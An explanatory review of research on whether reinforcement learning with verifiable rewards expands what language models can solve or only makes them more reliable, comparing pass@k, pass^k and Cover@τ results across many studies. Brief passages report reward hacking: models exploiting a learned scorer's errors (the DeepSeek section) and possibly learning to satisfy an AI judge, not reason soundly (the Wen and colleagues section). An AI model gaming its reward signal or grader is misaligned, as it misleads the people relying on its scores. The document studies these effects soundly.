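# Does reinforcement learning turn occasional success into reliable success in language models?

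## How models are trained on checkable answers and how success is counted

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a large language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or coding tasks with a set of tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Models trained this way get far more answers right on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether the training enables a model to solve problems it could not solve before or makes it reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

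All of this happens after pretraining. A language model is a network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Pretraining starts from random parameters and adjusts them, over trillions of tokens of existing text, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. This procedure reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality, so the model learns from incorrect algebra as well as correct algebra (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). To answer a question, the model draws a token from its probabilities, adds it to the text and draws again until the answer is complete. Because the draws are random, the model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. It therefore has a success rate, p, between 0 and 1 for each problem.

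Here, "base model" means the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion. Often this model has only been pretrained, but sometimes developers have already tuned it on worked examples or instructions.

### One training step

A common recipe for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A step begins with one problem and a group of G rollouts, a rollout being one complete sampled attempt, reasoning and final answer together. The verifier, which is the automatic check, gives each rollout a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The procedure then compares each rollout with the rest of its group by computing an advantage:

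advantage of rollout i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages sum to zero. If only one of the eight were correct, it would get +2.65, and if only one were wrong, it would get −2.65. The rarer outcome in a group always carries the larger weight per rollout.

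The procedure then updates the model's parameters so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage become less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces a pointless detour in a correct solution as much as the step that solved the problem, and it discourages a good opening in a failed attempt along with the rest. To prevent abrupt changes to the model, clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved outside a set range around its old value, and a penalty limits drift from a reference copy of the model. The updated model then produces the next groups of rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

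Wang and colleagues show that pretraining and RLVR share a mathematical form in which each token's log-probability is adjusted by some coefficient. Pretraining uses text from outside the model and a coefficient that is always 1, while RLVR uses the model's own output and, apart from terms that limit the update, a coefficient equal to the advantage. RLVR's only source of solutions is therefore what the model happens to sample, and much of the later argument depends on this limit.

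A problem provides a correctness signal only when its group of rollouts contains both successes and failures. If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. In *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), the training code collects samples with nonzero advantage in a buffer and updates the model only when the buffer is full. The developers of OLMo 3, a fully open model, discard groups with identical rewards and draw new ones. They also don't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so inflates the advantages on problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves.

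*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on worked examples. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. For mathematics, the verifier compared a final answer in a fixed format with the known one. For code, it compiled the program and ran it against test cases. A separate rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning inside designated tags. The team used rules instead of a learned scoring model because, in its experience, models learn to exploit a learned scorer's errors during large-scale training. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of single attempts that succeeded rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

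### Three measures of success

That AIME figure is a pass@1 score: the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over problems. Two other measures answer different questions. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k of them do, again averaged over problems. For one problem with success rate p, the three are p, 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. With ten attempts they come out like this:

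| Success rate p | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 18.3% | practically 0 (about 10⁻¹⁷) |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 95% | practically 100% | 59.9% |

A model that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds 95% of the time have nearly the same pass@10 but very different pass^10 scores. On pass^10, the 50% model scores about the same as the 2% model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states that by k = 10, pass@k approaches 100% while pass^k falls to 0%. This describes middling success rates fairly well, but the top and bottom rows of the table show how much the results depend on p.

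*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k to test Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Three of the problems printed in the paper had single-sample success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At a rate of 0.005, a single attempt almost always fails, but 100 attempts have a 39% chance of including at least one success.

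A correct answer among 100 attempts is useful only if it can be identified. A further-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample, and 77.5% when unit tests were used to choose among 100 samples. Without the tests, choosing the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token solved only 44.5%. Pass@k is in effect best-of-n (drawing n attempts and keeping the best) with a selection method that always recognizes a correct answer.

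Customer service has no automatic check to pick a correct attempt out of several, so an agent (a model that acts through software tools) needs to handle each request correctly the first time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on requests from simulated shoppers and airline passengers. It proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k trials of a task, averaged across tasks. On the retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded about 61% of the time on one trial, but could be expected to succeed in all eight trials on about 25% of tasks.

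If every retail task had had the same success rate of 0.61, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, rather than that 25%. The agent must have completed some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. Success rates varied widely in the Codex results too. A uniform rate of 0.288 would put pass@100 at practically 100%, so the actual 70.2% means that a good many problems had success rates well below one in a hundred. The dispute over RLVR is about this variation between problems, which an average pass@1 doesn't show.

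Measuring any of this takes some care. The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to measure p from a handful of samples and put it into 1 − (1 − p)^k, but Chen and colleagues show that this is biased, and on average it comes out too low. Their remedy is to draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and ask what fraction of all possible k-sized subsets contains at least one success:

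pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the eight rollouts with two successes, this gives a pass@4 of 1 − 15/70, or 79%, compared with 68% from the obvious formula. Yao and colleagues give the corresponding estimate for pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k). *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the pass@k formula requires the n samples to be independent draws from the model on the same prompt, and n to be reasonably large relative to k. It also warns against treating the test cases run on a single program as separate attempts.

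Success rates also depend on sampling settings. One of these, temperature, controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since variety helps when only one of many attempts has to succeed. So p describes a model together with its sampling settings, and a fair comparison before and after training has to account for those settings.

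### New problems or better odds

Each nine of reliability is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Nines matter most when a model has to succeed many times in a row. Going from one nine to two raises pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, by only 9 percentage points, but it raises pass^10, the chance that ten attempts all succeed, from 35% to 90%.

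Reach is the set of problems a model solves at least once within a stated number of attempts. The number must be stated because even tokens drawn uniformly at random would produce a correct solution given astronomically many attempts, as Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. With 256 attempts, a model has a 99.4% chance of solving a problem at least once if its success rate on that problem is 0.02. A problem can also stay out of reach because the task itself is broken, which Anthropic says is the usual cause when a frontier model fails a task in all of 100 trials.

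Sharpening means making solutions the model could already produce more likely, without adding new ones. For example, training might raise the chance of solving a problem on a single attempt from p = 0.02 to p = 0.95 by making an existing line of solution more common. This is a large practical gain, but it barely changes the chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

Suppose a base model faces 100 problems. It solves 60 of them half the time and the other 40 never, so its pass@1 is 30%. After training, its pass@1 is 50%. The model could have become more reliable on the 60 problems it could already solve, with its success rate on them rising to 83% while the other 40 stay at zero. Pass@100 then remains at 60%, and pass^10 climbs from below 0.1% to about 10%. The same gain in pass@1 could also come from the model learning to solve the other 40 problems half the time, with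 no change on the original 60. Pass@100 then rises to 100%, and pass^10 stays at about 0.1%.

RLVR may raise the success rate only on problems the model already solves some of the time, or it may also do so on problems the model almost never solves. The training step seems to favour the first possibility. In the DeepSeek run, each question came up once or twice, with 16 attempts each time. If the model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, a group of 16 has a 28% chance of containing a success. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, even 32 attempts have only a 0.3% chance of containing a success, and without one there is nothing to reinforce on that problem.

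Training on problems a model sometimes solves may also help it with problems it has never solved, including ones outside the training set, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. The direct test is to compare pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, before and after training, with k in the hundreds. Yue and colleagues did this for a range of models in 2025 and found that first-try success rose after training, but the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts did not.

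## The finding that first-try success rises while reach does not

Yue and colleagues mostly compared trained models that other groups had released with their base models. For mathematics, they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project, had trained a version of each with GRPO on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH), rewarding only correct answers. The comparison also included Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models with strong AIME scores. The six test sets ranged in difficulty from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME.

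For code, they tested two models. One was a 7B (7-billion-parameter) model that its developers had trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems. The other was DeepCoder-14B, which they describe as the most powerful open coding model trained with RLVR. The main test set was 279 LiveCodeBench problems published between August 2024 and January 2025. For images, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts pictures as well as text, on geometry problems. They then tested it on two sets of visual mathematics questions with the multiple-choice items removed. The coding and image models started from versions that developers had already tuned, because RLVR on a purely pretrained model tends to be unstable in those areas.

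Both models in a pair received the same prompt, with no worked examples. The temperature was 0.6, and sampling was limited to the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Answers to mathematics problems could be up to 16,384 tokens long. The team drew 128 answers per problem on most of the mathematics sets and 1,024 on the small AIME and AMC competition sets. Base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical text without examples, so this setup probably put them at a disadvantage.

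At k = 1, the trained models scored higher in every comparison. As k grew, the base models improved faster, caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts, and finished higher. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level problems, the 32B base model was about 9% ahead of its trained version at k = 128, or roughly two dozen problems. On AIME, Oat-Zero and DAPO started nearly 30% above their base models but finished behind them. The curves for code and images followed the same pattern. The code results matter most because flawed reasoning can sometimes produce the right number in math, but a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

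Yue and colleagues also ran their own training, so that they could watch the two measures move. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and held back another 821 for testing. All figures are percentages:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, held-out problems | pass@256, held-out problems |
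|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell by two points. On held-out problems, the first 150 steps added 15 points to pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than one point, while the next 300 steps added only 3 points to pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by more than 4.

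The narrowing is also less certain than the rise in first-try success. When the team compared six training algorithms, pass@256 on the held-out problems was between 67.0% and 69.7%, against 69.1% for the base model, and three of the six finished slightly above the base model. On MATH500, an easier set, all six finished slightly above it. The evidence that training did not widen reach much is therefore stronger than the evidence that it always narrows it.

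### Where the extra first-try successes come from

To find where the gain in pass@1 came from, Yue and colleagues sorted the Minerva problems by success rate before and after training. After training, far more problems had success rates near 1, and fewer had rates such as 0.1 or 0.2. The number at exactly 0 also rose. Training had made the model reliable on many problems it used to solve only occasionally, but it now consistently failed some others.

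The lists of solved problems fit this account. On the 30 AIME problems, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a range of LiveCodeBench problems that the paper lists individually, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

Solving the same problems doesn't prove that the two models solve them in the same way. To test that, the researchers used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

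perplexity = exp(−average log-probability the model gives to each token)

For each of two AIME problems, the researchers drew 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the trained one, then computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. A perplexity of 1.5 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric average probability of 1/1.5, or about 67%. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so they were the kind of text the base model already tended to write.

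The test used only two problems, and averaging over tokens can hide a crucial step that the base model would be very unlikely to produce. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on a single step to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That step raises the perplexity of the whole response by only 1.4%. The test shows that trained models mostly produce tokens that are likely under the base model, but it would probably miss one rare idea in an otherwise ordinary solution.

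Lost randomness explains only part of the gap between the trained and base models after their curves cross. Training makes a model's choice of tokens more predictable, so its 256 attempts resemble one another, and a higher temperature might recover the missing solutions. To test this, the researchers measured the base model's entropy (how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens) at a temperature of 0.6, then raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched. On the AMC problems, this took a temperature of 0.9. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

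Two changes to the training itself didn't close the gap either. Using 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 raised pass@k a little at high k, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Adding a penalty for drifting from the base model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model, a different method from reinforcement learning, raised pass@k at every k.

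### Counting problems gained and lost

One objection is that the training was too modest to show what reinforcement learning can do. AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in The Decoder, found the results unsurprising but called the MATH and GSM8K datasets "not great for showing the fundamental limits of RL training." Yue acknowledged that the study focused on models trained with reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained base, whereas commercial reasoning models go through additional stages first.

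Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested models with more training. Their main example is ProRL-1.5B, which Nvidia researchers made by training an already distilled reasoning model for unusually long, with measures to keep it exploring. Wu and colleagues also sampled many more attempts per problem, with 4,096 or 8,192 in mathematics, at least 1,024 in most other subjects, and up to 16,384 on some logic puzzles. They then compared the models problem by problem, because gains and losses can cancel out in the total. They counted a problem as gained if only the trained model solved it in any attempt, and as lost if only the starting model did.

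| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
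| Kangheng-OVR-7B (images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Two identical models would also show some gains and losses, because a rarely solved problem can be solved in one batch of samples and not in the next, but chance would split these about evenly. A split of 48 gained to 175 lost is far from even, while Phi-4's 16 to 23 and the image model's 3 to 4 could easily be chance. The net loss is smaller for larger models: 127 problems for each of the 1.5B models, 28 and 60 for the 7B language models, and 15 and 7 for the 14B models. Different developers trained these models with different recipes, so size may not be the reason.

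On some of the logic puzzles, reliability improved greatly but reach did not. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL succeeded in 96% of single attempts and its starting model in 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every problem. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL succeeded in 28% of single attempts and the starting model in 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% of the problems and the starting model 40%. ProRL did gain reach on three other kinds of puzzle, where it was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tried. Wu and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to combine steps the starting model could perform only unreliably, or to put its answers into the form the verifier accepts. They had already relaxed the answer format for the starting model, because ProRL had trained on puzzles from the same collection.

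Their measurements also help explain why raising the temperature didn't restore reach. For ProRL, average entropy per token rose during training, from 0.44 to 0.52. But the entropy of its final answers, which measures how widely 32 attempts at a problem spread over different answers, fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Randomness in individual tokens is therefore a poor guide to how many different answers a model will try.

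Further training does not have to cause these losses. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of problems in two ways, using either RLVR or supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked solutions. On Minerva, the RLVR model scored 40.8% with a single attempt and the fine-tuned model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9% of the problems, compared with 63.2% for the base model and 55.2% for the RLVR model.

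### Retests in 2026

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, repeated the comparison on a newer model, Qwen3-14B, after 200 steps of training on mathematics. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Verma cancelled a longer run because of these results. The test set had only 30 problems, so the fall in pass@64 is the difference between 20 solved problems and 19, which is weak evidence of a decline. The results are stronger evidence against a large expansion of reach, because the trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed.

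*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Chen Yang, 2026) retested nine released models, including the four SimpleRL-Zoo models from the original study, on 1,000 problems. It treated a crossing as established only if the data showed both a clear lead for the trained model at some small k and a clear deficit at some larger one. All four SimpleRL-Zoo curves crossed visibly, at between 25 and 74 attempts, but noise could account for the later deficit in three of them. The fourth passed the test narrowly, then failed after a correction for the number of models tested. The crossings may still be real, because in Yang's simulations one such comparison had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a real deficit of the size estimated.

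A short limit on answer length can hide part of the starting model's reach. Starting models tend to write longer answers than the trained versions, so they run out of tokens more often, which counts as failure. For one 1.5B pair with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the starting model hit the limit in 30.6% of attempts and the trained one in 12.2%, and the curves didn't cross. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens on the same problems, they crossed clearly.

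Chen Yang then ran a cleaner test with the long limit, on 1,060 competition problems chosen to avoid overlap with the training data:

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 (points) | Lead at k = 128 (points) | Established crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

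In the two larger models, training raised first-try success with no detectable loss of reach and little or no gain in it. In separate runs from a 1.5B base model, all four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. The deficits came from a small minority of problems. On two AIME problems, the starting model succeeded in 14 of 128 attempts each, but after ProRL's training it succeeded in 105 attempts on one and none on the other. Across the models Yang examined, success collapsed in this way on 2% to 3% of the problems the starting model could solve, and the trained model usually repeated one wrong answer.

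*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) breaks down the gain in pass@1 for 20 released models of 1.5B to 32B parameters, all trained from models that already reasoned at length. It divides each gain into three parts: finishing more answers before the tokens run out, being right more often on finished answers (reliability), and solving new problems. New problems are those on which the starting model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong, and the reverse cases are subtracted. On physics problems, the average gain was 4.6 points, of which 1.7 came from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from new problems.

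Newly solved problems added no more than 2.1 points for any model on any of the four test sets. Eight failed attempts are a low bar for calling a problem new, since a model that solves it 5% of the time will fail all eight about two-thirds of the time. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, five still counted as new after further sampling and a reading of the solutions.

Factual recall shows a milder version of the same result. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested models on three sets of trivia questions. The trained versions had a large lead up to 64 attempts, but it shrank as the number approached 256. The paper interprets this as training making knowledge the models already had easier to retrieve, while adding few new facts.

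*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a clear exception. It trained a 27B model to write formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, the reinforcement-learning model solved 96.3% and the model it started from solved 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. It also solved more problems with 8 attempts (88.2%) than the starting model did with 256. The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had almost no problems left to solve. A few thousand more attempts might show how much of the gap comes from greater reach and how much from needing fewer attempts, but the starting model could not match the trained one with any number of attempts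 a developer would normally use.

All these models are small. The largest has 32 billion parameters and many have 1.5 billion, whereas DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, has 671 billion. The training runs were often small too. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run used about 460,000 attempts, while DeepSeek's used 5.3 million. The companies with the most capable models generally don't release the base versions, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on them. The evidence also comes mainly from tasks where a model gives one answer to one prompt. Yue and colleagues say this may explain the limit they found, and suggest that a model acting over many turns, with feedback from its environment, might find solutions that it would never have sampled after pretraining alone.

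## What many-sample success can and cannot show

Yue and colleagues concluded from their pass@k curves that RLVR had taught the models no new reasoning. That conclusion holds only if a correct final answer means that the model solved the problem, one success in k attempts is a fair test of whether a model can solve a problem, and the gap between the base and trained models' curves is larger than chance would produce. Each assumption fails in some of the published comparisons.

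### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In mathematics, the verifier checks only the final answer, which a model can guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would have a 12% chance of guessing correctly at least once in 128 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024, the number Yue and colleagues used on AIME. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a base model that gives many different answers has more chances to guess correctly than a trained model that keeps repeating one.

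*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning that leads to it) are both correct. It uses the usual pass@k formula, but c is now the number of attempts that pass both tests. If 10 of 1,024 attempts reach the correct answer but none of them by correct reasoning, pass@1024 is 1 and CoT-Pass@1024 is 0.

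An earlier version of Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) includes a base model's answer to an AIME problem about colouring the corners of an octagon red or blue. The model counted the colourings that meet a condition, separately for zero to four blue corners, and got 1, 8, 20, 40 and 46. The correct counts are 1, 8, 28, 56 and 22. Both lists add up to 115, so the final answer was right although three of the five counts were wrong. The errors may have cancelled by luck, or the model may have seen the answer in pretraining.

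Reading every solution by hand would take too long, so Wen and colleagues had an 8B reasoning model check each chain of thought three times. They compared DAPO-32B with its base model, a pair that Yue and colleagues had also tested. On ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up. With the reasoning check, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data cutoff.

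The check made much less difference in other tests. On MATH-500 and AMC, the base model also found valid solutions given enough attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement, probably because the benchmark includes many physics problems with free-form answers, while DAPO trained only on math problems with integer answers. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, whose starting model had already learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, did not clearly solve a wider range of AIME problems than that starting model, even with the check.

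For code, where guessing rarely works, Wen and colleagues used plain pass@k and still found a gain. AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its starting model on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, with up to 1,024 attempts. Skywork-OR1-7B also stayed ahead of its starting model on the one version they tested, and its lead at large k came entirely from medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite with two other coding models, but these gains show that training does not always leave pass@k flat on code.

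The AIME result depends on the judge. If the judge sometimes accepts bad reasoning, that probably helps the base model, which gets more answers right by luck. The judge's instructions list missing steps as an error, so it may reject sound reasoning that skips steps, which would hurt whichever model writes more briefly. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that their training results may instead show that the model learned to write reasoning in which this particular judge finds no errors.

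Yue and colleagues had foreseen the guessing problem and read some solutions themselves. They looked at problems that a model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts, and asked whether any of the correct answers came with valid reasoning:

| Problem set | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, without guessable problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
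| Visual mathematics | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

These checks show that a base model's rare successes are often real solutions, but they cover few problems. The AIME check started from only 18 of the 30 problems, because the team had removed 12 that the base model could occasionally answer without writing any reasoning. The main AIME curves still include those 12, although the curves for the other 18 looked similar.

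The standard was also lenient at least once. Yue and colleagues present a base model's solution to an AIME problem about residents who own various items as an example of correct reasoning. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it still reaches the right answer, 73. A strict judge would reject this solution, but a teacher might give it most of the marks because the final equation is sound. The two teams may therefore disagree partly about what counts as correct reasoning.

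Rewarding answers alone can still improve the reasoning behind them. Suppose a share s of attempts reason soundly, and that sound reasoning reaches the right answer with probability α, unsound reasoning with a lower probability β. Wen and colleagues show that in a large group the average advantages under GRPO are:

sound attempts: (1 − s)(α − β) / σ

unsound attempts: −s(α − β) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With s = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, sound attempts average about +2.24 and unsound ones −0.25. A lucky guess gets the same reward as any other correct answer, but most unsound attempts fail, so training makes unsound reasoning less common overall. This effect stops once every attempt in a group gets the right answer. When Wen and colleagues ran the DAPO recipe themselves, the model learned to answer most of its training problems correctly nearly every time. On a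 typical problem of this kind, the judge still faulted the reasoning in about 30% of the correct answers.

### How many attempts should count

Given unlimited attempts and no restriction on which tokens it may draw, a language model eventually solves every problem, because it gives every token some probability. Choosing tokens at random would also work eventually, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it would produce a particular 1,000-token solution only about once in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ attempts. Yue and colleagues reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. That answers the objection about unlimited attempts, but researchers still have to choose k, the number of attempts allowed. On one set of olympiad problems, Yue and colleagues allowed the Qwen models 128 attempts and Llama 1,024, because the Llama base model was weaker.

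Testing whether a model solves a problem within k attempts roughly separates problems by the model's success rate. The model has an even chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts when its success rate on that problem is about 0.7/k, which is 0.5% for 128 attempts and 0.07% for 1,024. A problem with a success rate near this threshold can be solved in one test and missed in the next, even with no training in between. For example, a model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all 128 attempts in a given test.

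Results at one k are also a poor guide to results at much larger k. Chen Yang compares two problems with success rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. In 256 attempts, a model will most likely solve neither. In 4,096 attempts, it has a 98% chance of solving the first and a 4% chance of solving the second. Yang fitted a statistical model to results from 256 attempts and used it to predict the gap between trained and base models at 4,096 attempts. The central prediction was a lead of 1.2 points for one GRPO-trained model and a deficit of 0.3 points for a model fine-tuned on worked solutions. Direct sampling put the GRPO model 0.3 points behind the base model and the fine-tuned one 0.8 points ahead. The prediction intervals included both results but were too wide to settle whether the trained or base model was ahead.

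*Beyond Pass@k* proposes Cover@τ, which sets a required success rate instead of a number of attempts. It is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts, so Cover@0.8 counts only problems the model gets right at least 80% of the time. Suppose model A is right half the time on every problem, while model B is always right on half the problems and always wrong on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts per problem, A solves 99.9% of the problems at least once, while B still solves 50%. But Cover@0.8 is 0% for A and 50% for B.

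Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

At k = 1, pass@k weights every threshold equally. As k grows, the weight shifts towards thresholds near zero, and at k = 256 the weighted average threshold is only 0.4%. Comparing models at that k therefore gives almost no information about their reliability. The formula also means that a base model can overtake its trained version on pass@k only if its Cover@τ is higher at some threshold, but that threshold may be far below any success rate a user would accept.

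*Beyond Pass@k* gives an example from OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems. The test set for one probability task has only 30 distinct answers, so picking among them at random would solve about 99% of the problems within 128 attempts. On a version of this task that differed from the training problems, the starting model scored far higher than the trained models on pass@k at large k. It also scored well on Cover@τ at thresholds below 1%, but its score was much lower at a threshold of 2.5%.

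The paper also tested models on five OMEGA tasks and on integration problems, in each case with test problems of a different kind from the training ones. All figures are percentages:

| Model | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMEGA, starting model | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| OMEGA, after GRPO | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| Integration, starting model | 49.7 | 55.7 | 39.7 |
| Integration, after GRPO | 59.7 | 66.0 | 48.7 |

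On OMEGA, the share of problems the model solves at least 80% of the time rose elevenfold, a change that would barely show up in pass@k at large k. Someone still has to choose the threshold τ, but they can base it on how the model will be used. A proof-search program with a perfect checker can work with a success rate of 0.1%, while an agent that handles refunds needs a rate close to 100%.

### Telling a crossing from noise

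Some papers put a separate error bar on pass@k at each value of k. Yang points out that these bars cannot establish that two pass@k curves cross, because the estimates at neighbouring values of k come from the same attempts. Fifty consecutive differences below zero may therefore reflect a single unlucky sample of problems.

Yang's test gives both models the same problems. At each k, it subtracts the base model's estimated pass@k from the trained model's on each problem, then averages the differences to get a curve. To see how much of the curve could be noise, it multiplies each problem's deviation from the average by a random number, using the same number for that problem at every k, and recomputes the curve. It repeats this 4,000 times, then draws a band wide enough to hold the whole true curve with about 95% confidence. The test counts a crossing only if the entire band is above zero at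 some k and below zero at some larger k. For DeepScaleR-1.5B on 1,060 competition problems, the band was above zero up to 10 attempts and below zero from 61 onwards, so the trained model first fell behind between 11 and 61 attempts.

Under the shorter token limits common in earlier work, no crossing survived correction for multiple tests. The 7B SimpleRL-Zoo model came closest, but its band dropped below zero only from 114 attempts onward, and by less than a tenth of a point. DeepScaleR also appeared to fall behind under a limit of about 16,000 tokens, but on 500 new problems it stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 64.

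Many benchmarks are too small for this kind of test. When k equals the number of attempts drawn, the difference in pass@k is the number of problems gained minus the number lost, divided by the total. On the 30 AIME problems, Yue and colleagues' trained 7B model lost four and gained none. If gains and losses were equally likely, all four changes would go the same way one time in eight. DeepScaleR lost 33 of the 1,060 problems and gained 12, a split that would rarely occur by chance.

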